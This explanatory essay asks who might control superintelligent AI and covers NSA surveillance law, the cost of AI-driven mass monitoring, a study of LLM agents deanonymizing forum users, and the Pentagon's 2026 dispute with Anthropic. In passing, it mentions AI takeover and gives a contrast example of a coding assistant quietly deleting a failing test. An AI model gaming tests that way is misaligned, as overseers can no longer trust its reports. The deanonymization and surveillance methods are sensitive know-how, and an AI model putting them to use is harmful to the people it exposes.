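# Who would control superintelligent AI: fears of misuse by US agencies, China, Russia and private companies

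## What people fear, and the terms needed to follow the argument

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One such system could do the work of a research institute, a law firm and a military planning staff better than the people who work there now. As of December 2026, no public model is that good. The strongest models beat leading experts at some tasks, including parts of mathematics, but still do some ordinary office work worse than a competent employee. They are improving fast, though, and governments, companies and campaigners already argue about who should control a superintelligent system if somebody builds one. People worry most about control by US intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the governments of China and Russia, and the private companies that build today's strongest models.

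### Three different fears

People who fear superintelligence may be afraid of different things. One common fear is that AI will escape human control altogether. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside machines a thousand times smarter than people. Another fear is that AI will give too many people dangerous abilities, so that a small terrorist group could design a pathogen or a criminal gang could shut down a power grid.

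A separate fear is of a bad controller. In this case, the AI works exactly as its makers intended, but its owner wants to use it to watch everyone, manipulate what people believe, or hold power that nobody can take back. The dispute over who should control superintelligence is mostly about this fear.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) draws much the same line. It lists AI takeover as one danger and a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" as another. Alignment means getting an AI system to do reliably what its makers intend. For example, an aligned coding assistant whose program fails a test reports the failure and does not quietly delete the test. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of humanity's other problems but not all of them. Some will arrive before it does, and some remedies, such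 as agreements to share power, are only feasible if people work on them beforehand. They are disagreeing with a view they think is common among people who expect superintelligence, that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything, or succeeds and lets the AI solve the remaining problems.

It matters which fear a person has, because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Good alignment protects people from a runaway AI, but it also gives a would-be dictator a perfectly obedient staff. Keeping the strongest models in a few secure buildings makes them harder for terrorists to obtain, but it gives whoever runs the buildings more power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges this trade-off, listing the possibility that concentrated power would reduce other risks from AI among the main arguments against working on the problem.

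The fears overlap at one point, because any controller may be wrong about being in control. Most arguments about bad controllers leave out this possibility and rest on the large assumption that alignment works.

### Controllers, concentration and singletons

A controller is the person or body whose instructions an AI system follows. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is their controller because its staff decide what the models learn and what they must refuse, while customers can give instructions only within those limits. Control can also shift without any change in the software. A government that gains the power to force a company to retrain its model becomes a controller too, regardless of who legally owns the company.

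Power concentration is a state in which very few people make the important decisions and nobody else can check them. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 those advisers draft most of the proposals and filter most of the news, and Apex and one other company steer every major decision without having used force. This slow capture of a government from inside is one way to concentrate power. Another is an AI-enabled coup, in which AI does the work that once took many human supporters.

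A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. A country would have one if its AI could disable every other country's weapons in one night. A country with such a lead might not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which may or may not have been a decisive lead, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union.

If someone uses such a lead, the result might be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would be singletons, so the term is neutral and does not mean the same thing as concentrated power.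 Voters in a singleton could share power widely, and a dictator can hold all the power in one country without ruling the world.

### Where the idea came from

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by November 1998, when he wrote in a mailing-list message that he was "still looking for a really good definition". He published one in a philosophy journal in 2006. A bullet point in that paper describes the fear people have today, that one state, elite group or individual will get superintelligence first and use it to harm everyone else or to take enormous amounts of resources. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up, and that surveillance and mind control might then keep it in power permanently. He also thought that a singleton could do a lot of good, for instance by ending arms races, and that one would more likely than not form eventually.

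In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because Stalin and Mao died and their successors no longer wanted to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the usual explanation, that the Communist systems did not work, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death.

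They had lost heart partly because they could see that neighboring countries were richer and freer. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea has, but then it learns nothing from outside and falls behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that totalitarian rule would be far more durable if some technology solved the problem of succession, or if there were a world government, since there would then be no freer country to envy and no rival to fall behind.

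Surveillance plays a small part in Caplan's account. The later Soviet leaders kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so better cameras would have added little. The danger to the regime came from party members who secretly doubted it. Caplan imagined brain scans, genetic screening and longer lives for dictators as ways a regime might deal with this. He did not discuss AI officials, but they seem to fit his argument at least as well, because a government staffed by AI systems that keep obeying their controller would have fewer human officials who might doubt it.

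Caplan put at 5% the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His figure was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, and they mostly show how much weight he put on there being many countries. In a 2008 post on the blog site Econlib, he told readers that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

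Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. In a footnote in the chapter, Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could rearrange world politics. Nobody has settled the disagreement since.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses that question at length and made the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" familiar. In Bostrom's analysis, much depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one and how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-week transition before the others started, but it would go through a ten-year transition alongside several of them. Most of the book, though, is about keeping the AI itself under control, and that part made it famous.

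### Who has the strongest models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, a few US companies make the best ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are the leading public models. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how large their lead is.

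Chinese developers are some months behind their American rivals. Their greater weakness is that they have far less compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI. But they make the best open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and each user controls their own copy.

Russia is well behind both. Its best-known developers, the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, do not make frontier models. People worry more about how Russia might use AI than about it reaching superintelligence first.

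This partly supports both sides of the old disagreement. The gap in model quality is only months, as Caplan would have predicted. But a rival that knows how to build a system may lack the chips to run many copies of it, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development.

### When the US government writes "Super Intelligence"

Official American documents on the subject are now harder to follow because federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Trump made this change in an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on September 29, 2026. The order changes only the name, so even a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. Giella reports that the order takes its definition from an existing law on AI, which covers any machine-based system that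 makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set.

The lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the law still uses the old term. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued, so an official plan from August and one from October may use different names for the same technology. Some pages use both names. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and that half of the twelve Office of Science projects listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

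Spelling helps a little. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words, but journalists mix them freely. Not everyone has accepted the change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that reach superintelligence or come close. For now, a federal announcement about Super Intelligence is not evidence that anyone in Washington plans to build a superintelligent system. A real plan to build one would also be harder to notice, since it could be described in the same words as a purchase of office chatbots.

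### The objection that all this is a distraction

Some critics think the debate about superintelligence itself does harm. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in *Noema* magazine in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of godlike machines benefits the people who build AI. It makes them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, justifies huge investments, and makes ordinary regulation seem trivial. He writes that the "speculative tyranny of superintelligence obscures the actual tyranny of surveillance capitalism". AI systems already set the pace of warehouse workers, pick out protesters by their faces and send police to particular neighbourhoods.

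O'Sullivan has a point about attention, since governments did set up bodies to study extreme future risks while the rules on workplace surveillance stayed weak. The essay is less convincing where it treats human-level AI as something whose predicted arrival is always pushed back, and another year of fast progress has weakened that argument.

Its main target is also the fear of a hostile machine. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho complains of the same neglect in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), writing that the political and economic risks of AI "have been overshadowed by fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots". People who worry about who will control AI can agree with him. They share O'Sullivan's concern when he asks at the end who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build.

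The best reply is that present and future abuses work in much the same way. 80,000 Hours points out that power is already concentrated, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. It argues that AI could add to this because large undertakings now need many people, who can refuse, and AI workforces could remove the need to persuade them. A far more capable system could also use the same camera network that identifies protesters today, and a legal limit on that network would restrain both uses. The proposed remedies overlap as well. O'Sullivan wants some computing resources in public or cooperative ownership, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers spread across democratic countries and access to the best models kept open to many parties. This particular fear also doesn't seem to be taking money from other causes, since 80,000 Hours knows of only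 a few dozen people who work on it.

One part of O'Sullivan's argument still holds despite the reply. He observes that companies justify their own speed by warning that somebody worse, usually China, might build superintelligence first. Fear of one controller then becomes a reason to restrain another less. Anyone who warns about a Chinese superintelligence can expect an American company or agency to quote the warning when it asks for fewer checks on itself.

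## The NSA's bulk surveillance and what AI would add to it

The NSA is the part of the US Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications. Many people distrust it because it once secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans. AI could look at everything the agency gathers, whereas its staff could only ever look at a small share.

### Spying on political opponents

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA copies of international telegrams without warrants for thirty years. The NSA had also kept a watch list of more than a thousand Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War, and picked their messages out of its foreign intercepts.

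The FBI had gone further. Its agents tried to break up lawful political groups, bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and mailed him a tape with an anonymous letter that he took as a demand to kill himself. Presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, had accepted political intelligence from the FBI.

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Officials who want to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes must convince a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court works in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

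### What Edward Snowden revealed

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The best-known program he exposed collected Americans' phone records indiscriminately, as Bang and Gallagher recall in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst could use a suspect's number to list everyone the suspect had called, and then everyone those people had called.

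The government relied on a section of the 2001 Patriot Act that let it demand records "relevant" to an investigation. In his essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the government's reasoning that every call record in the country was relevant because some of them might prove useful in a future investigation. The secret court accepted this for years. The NSA never got all the records, however. Officials told newspapers in 2014 that it was collecting less than a third, partly because it had trouble with mobile phones.

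Another program, PRISM, collected the content of emails, chats and stored files. The government gave internet companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple the email addresses or other identifiers of foreign targets, and the companies had to hand over the targets' communications. PRISM targeted particular foreigners instead of collecting in bulk as the phone program did, but it also collected whatever Americans had written to those foreigners.

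In January 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program. Congress then replaced it with a narrower one through the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and made the NSA request those connected to a particular number or other identifier. The NSA gave up the narrower program in 2019, after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to. PRISM continued because it rests on a different law.

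### Section 702 after its expiry date

That law is Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

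The NSA also collects Americans' messages when they write to a target. If it is watching an engineer in Istanbul who emails a cousin in Ohio, it gets the cousin's replies too. An FBI employee may later search the stored messages for the cousin's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. Privacy groups object most to this step, because the FBI would need a court order to wiretap the cousin directly.

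The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, by the official count in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. It had tightened its approval rules for these searches, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. The number of searches rose to 7,413 in 2025.

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, so it has to reconsider the law every few years (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*). In June 2026 it let the law lapse for the first time, after a quarrel over who would run the intelligence agencies. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used mortgage records to accuse several of the president's opponents of fraud. Democrats then opposed an extension (CBS News, *A key spy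 authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). Some Republicans were also uneasy. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, told reporters, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, NPR, 2026).

Section 702 expired on June 12, but the surveillance continues under a one-year approval that the secret court gave the government's procedures in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing approvals stay in force until they run out, and that companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. One advocacy group calculates that the approval ends on March 17, 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target.

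They might also try to act without Congress. In June, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The order would rely on the president's own authority.

The administration would prefer a new law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, leading Democrats on intelligence, have pushed for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes its seats in January. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, but in mid-November it was still unclear whether negotiators would do so. *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) presents the case against this plan from the Electronic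 Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a round-up by the privacy site anoni.net, reports that EFF and more than 25 other groups want to require a court order before any search for an American's private messages. It also notes that this rule would not protect foreigners, who are the program's only targets.

### Records that agencies can simply buy

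Government agencies can sometimes buy personal data instead of relying on Section 702 or a warrant. Phone apps and advertising networks record where people go and what they read online, and data brokers sell these records to anyone who pays. Bang and Gallagher name the Defense Department among the buyers, and report that Senator Ron Wyden also lists the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and Customs and Border Protection.

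In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Patel therefore overstates the point in writing that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a company. But agencies have treated purchases differently, arguing that anyone could buy the same data. A 2022 report for ODNI acknowledged that these records can reveal intimate facts about people and could be misused to pry into their private lives.

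In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require agencies to get a warrant before buying such data, but the Senate did not take it up. Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* reports that agencies have also begun to pool data they already hold. Immigration and Customs Enforcement now receives taxpayer data from the IRS, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger data from airport security.

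The law limits agencies' use of AI least when they apply it to data they have bought, and such data was central to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026.

### From collecting records to acting on them

Surveillance takes several steps, and AI does not change them all equally. Suppose an agency wants to know who has been talking to a reporter. It first collects records, such as the locations of every phone that has been near the reporter's home. It then links those records to people. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to somebody who lives there. Next, somebody has to interpret the records. A visitor might be a source, a plumber or a lover, and the agency can tell which only from their messages or habits. Finally, someone decides whom to question, prosecute or quietly have fired.

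Computers took over collecting surveillance data decades ago, and they can also link records that share a phone number or card number. But people had to interpret the data and decide what to do about it, so a state that wanted to watch everyone needed an enormous number of people.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of some 16 million. One percent of the population also served as informants, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. The same proportions in the United States would mean nearly 2 million employees and 3.4 million informants. Even with its large staff and network of informants, the Stasi could follow only some people closely.

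The number of people needed to read every American's messages is a good measure of what has changed. If each of 340 million Americans sends and receives 3,750 words of messages a day, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 15 minutes to read one person's messages for that day. Reading everyone's would take 10.6 million people working eight hours a day with no days off.

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model meant for large volumes of simple work, at $0.30 per million tokens. At that price, using it to read 3,750 words of messages (about 5,000 tokens) per American per day would cost about $186 million a year. The word count is a guess, but even if it were ten times too low, the cost would be under $2 billion. The agency would still have to obtain the messages, which the law mostly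 forbids and encryption often prevents.

The last step, choosing whom to act on, also used to depend on people who might refuse. The Windows on Theory post imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might be well-behaved and still take part, because it would see only one taxpayer's file and have no way to know why that person was chosen. A human auditor who reads the news might work it out. The public knows about the NSA's phone program only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked it, and an obedient AI workforce would not leak such a program.

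AI companies could train their models to refuse to help with mass surveillance, and some do. Patel doubts that this would prevent it for long. He expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, and a government can run those without the developer's permission.

### Putting names to anonymous writers

Records that contained only text used to be hard to link. A critic who posted under a false name was fairly safe unless a skilled investigator spent hours on the case. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether language models can now do the investigator's job.

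The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an AI agent a description of each user, drawn from the user's posts, and let it search the web. It named 226 of them correctly, or 67%, and 25 wrongly. It declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

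Web search is too slow and unpredictable for a large trial, so the researchers also built a system that matches profiles across two databases. One model extracts identifying details, such as a job, a city or a hobby. The system then searches for profiles with similar details, a stronger model compares the best candidates, and a final step assigns the match a confidence score. The researchers used the system to look for the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users in a pool of about 89,000 accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method, which had identified Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1%.

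A larger pool of candidates offers little protection. When set so that 90% of its answers were correct, the system found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 27% among 100 million, although that is far more candidates than they tested.

How much a person writes matters more. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, the system had to match each person's posts in one forum with their posts in others. At the 90% threshold, it succeeded for 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

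These results probably overstate the danger to careful people, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding and will have left more clues than a dissident would. The researchers did run one test on real redacted material, a set of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. Their agent identified 9 of 33 people and got 2 wrong, as far as the researchers could judge by hand.

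On the other hand, they used only public information and models from early 2026. An intelligence agency could also use location data it has bought, and today's models are better.

### The cost of watching every camera

Video is much more expensive to interpret than text. Patel assumes 100 million security cameras in the United States, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. That comes to about 315 trillion frames a year, which would cost about $31.5 billion to process.

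His inputs are fairly well supported. *AI and IP Security Camera Statistics You Should Know in 2025*, a blog post by the camera seller Camius, gives 85 to 90 million cameras. A seller's figure deserves some suspicion, but Security World Market's *US video surveillance market on target for 18 billion by 2030* reports shipments of 15.4 million in 2024, and six years at that rate would total about 92 million.

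The price is more doubtful. Google charges $0.30 per million tokens for images as well as text, and halves its prices for customers who can wait for their results. CloudPrice's *Qwen3 VL Flash* lists a small Chinese model that starts at $0.05. Patel also leaves out the model's answers, which companies charge for at a higher rate. The last column below adds the cost of a 30-token note, about twenty words, for each frame.

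| Price used | Cameras | Per million input tokens | Reading the frames, per year | With a short note on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's assumption | 100 million | $0.10 | $31.5 billion | not included |
| Google, standard | 90 million | $0.30 | $85.1 billion | $106.4 billion |
| Google, delayed results | 90 million | $0.15 | $42.6 billion | $53.2 billion |
| Qwen3 VL Flash | 90 million | $0.05 | $14.2 billion | $17.6 billion |

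The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on all of its intelligence agencies, so most of these sums are too high for now. But an agency could skip footage in which nothing happens, such as an empty parking lot at night. If a simple motion detector removed 95% of the frames, the $53.2 billion would fall to $2.7 billion. Patel also expects the price of any given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year. Prices may fall more slowly than that, but even a much slower decline would eventually make it affordable to analyze every frame.

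The main obstacle is probably access to the footage, not money, because most of these cameras belong to shops and households, and their footage sits on private recorders or company servers. Nazzaro quotes Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, as saying that the limit on surveillance has moved from collection to analysis. That seems right for bought data and for messages an agency already holds, but collection still limits video surveillance, partly for legal reasons.

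### Why false alarms restrain some governments more than others

Even an AI system that monitored everyone would have trouble finding rare targets such as terrorists. Suppose 1,000 of the 340 million people in the United States are plotting an attack, and the system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 340,000 innocent people, or about 343 false alarms for each plotter caught. This hypothetical system is far more accurate than any that has been shown to work on terrorism.

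Such a list is nearly useless to an agency that obeys the law. Somebody on it has a 0.3% chance of being a plotter, which is too low for a judge to sign a warrant. If one FBI agent spent a week on each name, checking the list would take about 6,800 years of work, enough to occupy half of the Bureau's special agents for a year. A lawful agency therefore has good reason to start from evidence about particular people.

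A repressive government can tolerate the errors. It can put 340,000 people on a no-travel list or take away their jobs without proving anything, and everyone else will learn to be careful. It is also usually looking for something much more common than terrorism, such as criticism of the government. If one person in ten were a critic, the same detector would flag 33.7 million critics and 306,000 loyal citizens, or 110 correct flags for every mistake.

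Some abuses target a person the government has already singled out, as the FBI did with Martin Luther King. An official who wants to ruin a particular senator or journalist can have AI go through years of that person's records for anything embarrassing or technically illegal. The rarity of terrorists doesn't matter in such cases, because the target is already known. Of all the uses discussed here, this one needs the least new technology and is the closest to what the Church Committee found.

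Better AI would help a lawful agency by doing the follow-up work. At the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid for each profile, a basic follow-up check of all 341,000 flagged people would cost about a million dollars. Their AI agents were only looking for names, and investigating a plot would take far more work, but it would still cost far less than 6,800 years of human agents' time. If the follow-up check were as accurate as the original screening and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 980 plotters and 340 innocent people. But the mistakes would be related, because a novelist who researches bombs would look suspicious both times unless the follow-up brought in new evidence. An excellent investigator finds such evidence, and a superintelligent one might find it for everyone on the list.

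An agency can also raise the threshold and accept that it will miss more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one anonymous account in 10,000 had a match to find, their system could find 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers correct. To do that, it could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. They tested it on 5,000 of those accounts, far too few to establish such a low error rate.

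Anyone who built a detector for terrorists would face the same difficulty. To produce only one false alarm per real plotter, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in about 343,000, and there are very few known plotters to test it on. Greater intelligence might make the detector that accurate, but the agency would still have trouble confirming it, and a careful agency would want to do so before acting.

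### The agencies' defense

The agencies reply that their present powers are narrower than critics suggest. ODNI says that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection. Staff must write down a reason for each foreign target, and Justice Department lawyers review every one of the NSA's targeting decisions. The agencies must report each violation they identify to the FISA court and to Congress, and the court can limit the program or end it. In January 2025, for example, the court turned down an FBI request to use a classified technique under another part of FISA, because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor.

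Officials also argue that the country would be less safe without these powers. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, as warning that losing Section 702 would "significantly impair U.S. security". Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) credits it with saving lives. The government says more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on it. The public can't check most of these claims. But reading the messages of 350,000 foreign targets probably produces something of value, and the oversight board that found the phone program useless judged Section 702 valuable.

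The strongest evidence that legal limits affect what the agencies do is the 94% fall in FBI searches over three years. Criticism, new rules and closer supervision brought about this change without a warrant requirement.

But those limits apply to collecting, keeping, sharing and searching communications. Very little law covers what an agency may infer with AI from records it already holds or has bought. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, disagrees that rules are lacking. He says in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the Defense Department's own policy on AI and autonomous weapons is sufficient. But a department can rewrite its own policy, and the phone program shows how broadly lawyers can interpret even a statute when only a secret court hears the argument.

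AI could also strengthen oversight. The Windows on Theory post argues that it can scale up monitoring of the government just as it scales up surveillance, and an AI auditor could check every search an agency makes and every inference it draws. This would reassure the public only if someone outside the executive branch controlled the auditor or at least saw its findings. The government is currently falling short on openness. In April 2026 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked it to publish the court's March order on Section 702 within 15 days, but it had not done so as of early December.

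## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance of Americans

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the government could blacklist the company.

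### A contract with two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the fullest account of the dispute, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

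Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

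In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same terms. An official told Axios that one of the three had agreed and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

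The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The same official said that an Anthropic executive then asked the software firm Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with Palantir or the Pentagon. Officials later cited an executive's question about a military operation as a reason to doubt that Claude would work when they needed it, although Amodei had told them that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

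### Why the word "lawful" mattered

Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on February 26 that it had "no interest" in doing this, which he said was illegal. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* includes both his statement and one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same day.

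Contrary to Parnell's account, no single American law forbids mass surveillance. The law restricts wiretaps and similar methods but leaves agencies largely free to buy location histories and analyze them with AI. Anthropic's ban would therefore have limited the Pentagon in ways the law does not.

Defense agencies had already used this freedom. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant for phone location data it had bought, and that it had searched Americans' data five times in two and a half years. That is far short of mass surveillance, but the agency's own approval rules kept the number down, and the executive branch can change those rules.

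Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location data for every phone in Ohio. It asks an AI model to write a file on each owner, listing the person's home, employer, church and doctor, and any nights spent elsewhere. The office does this without tapping any phones or opening any emails. Anthropic's contract would have forbidden it, but a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow it unless the department's lawyers found some other rule against it.

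In his statement, Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. He had told the Pentagon much the same in private emails, adding that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

He objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason. He thought today's models were too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Better AI would weaken this objection but strengthen the one about surveillance, because a more capable model can learn more from the same data.

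The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. The official who spoke to Axios said that there was a lot of gray area around both bans and that the military could not negotiate every use with a supplier. That is a fair point. If someone attacked an army base, for example, it would be unclear whether tracking the 5,000 phones that had been nearby counted as mass surveillance. "Lawful" is vague too, but the government has lawyers and courts to interpret it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

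### The deadline and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

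Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Parnell had written in his post that day that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

On February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. As he worded it, the ban covered even work unrelated to the military, so a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails.

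The negotiations went on regardless. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

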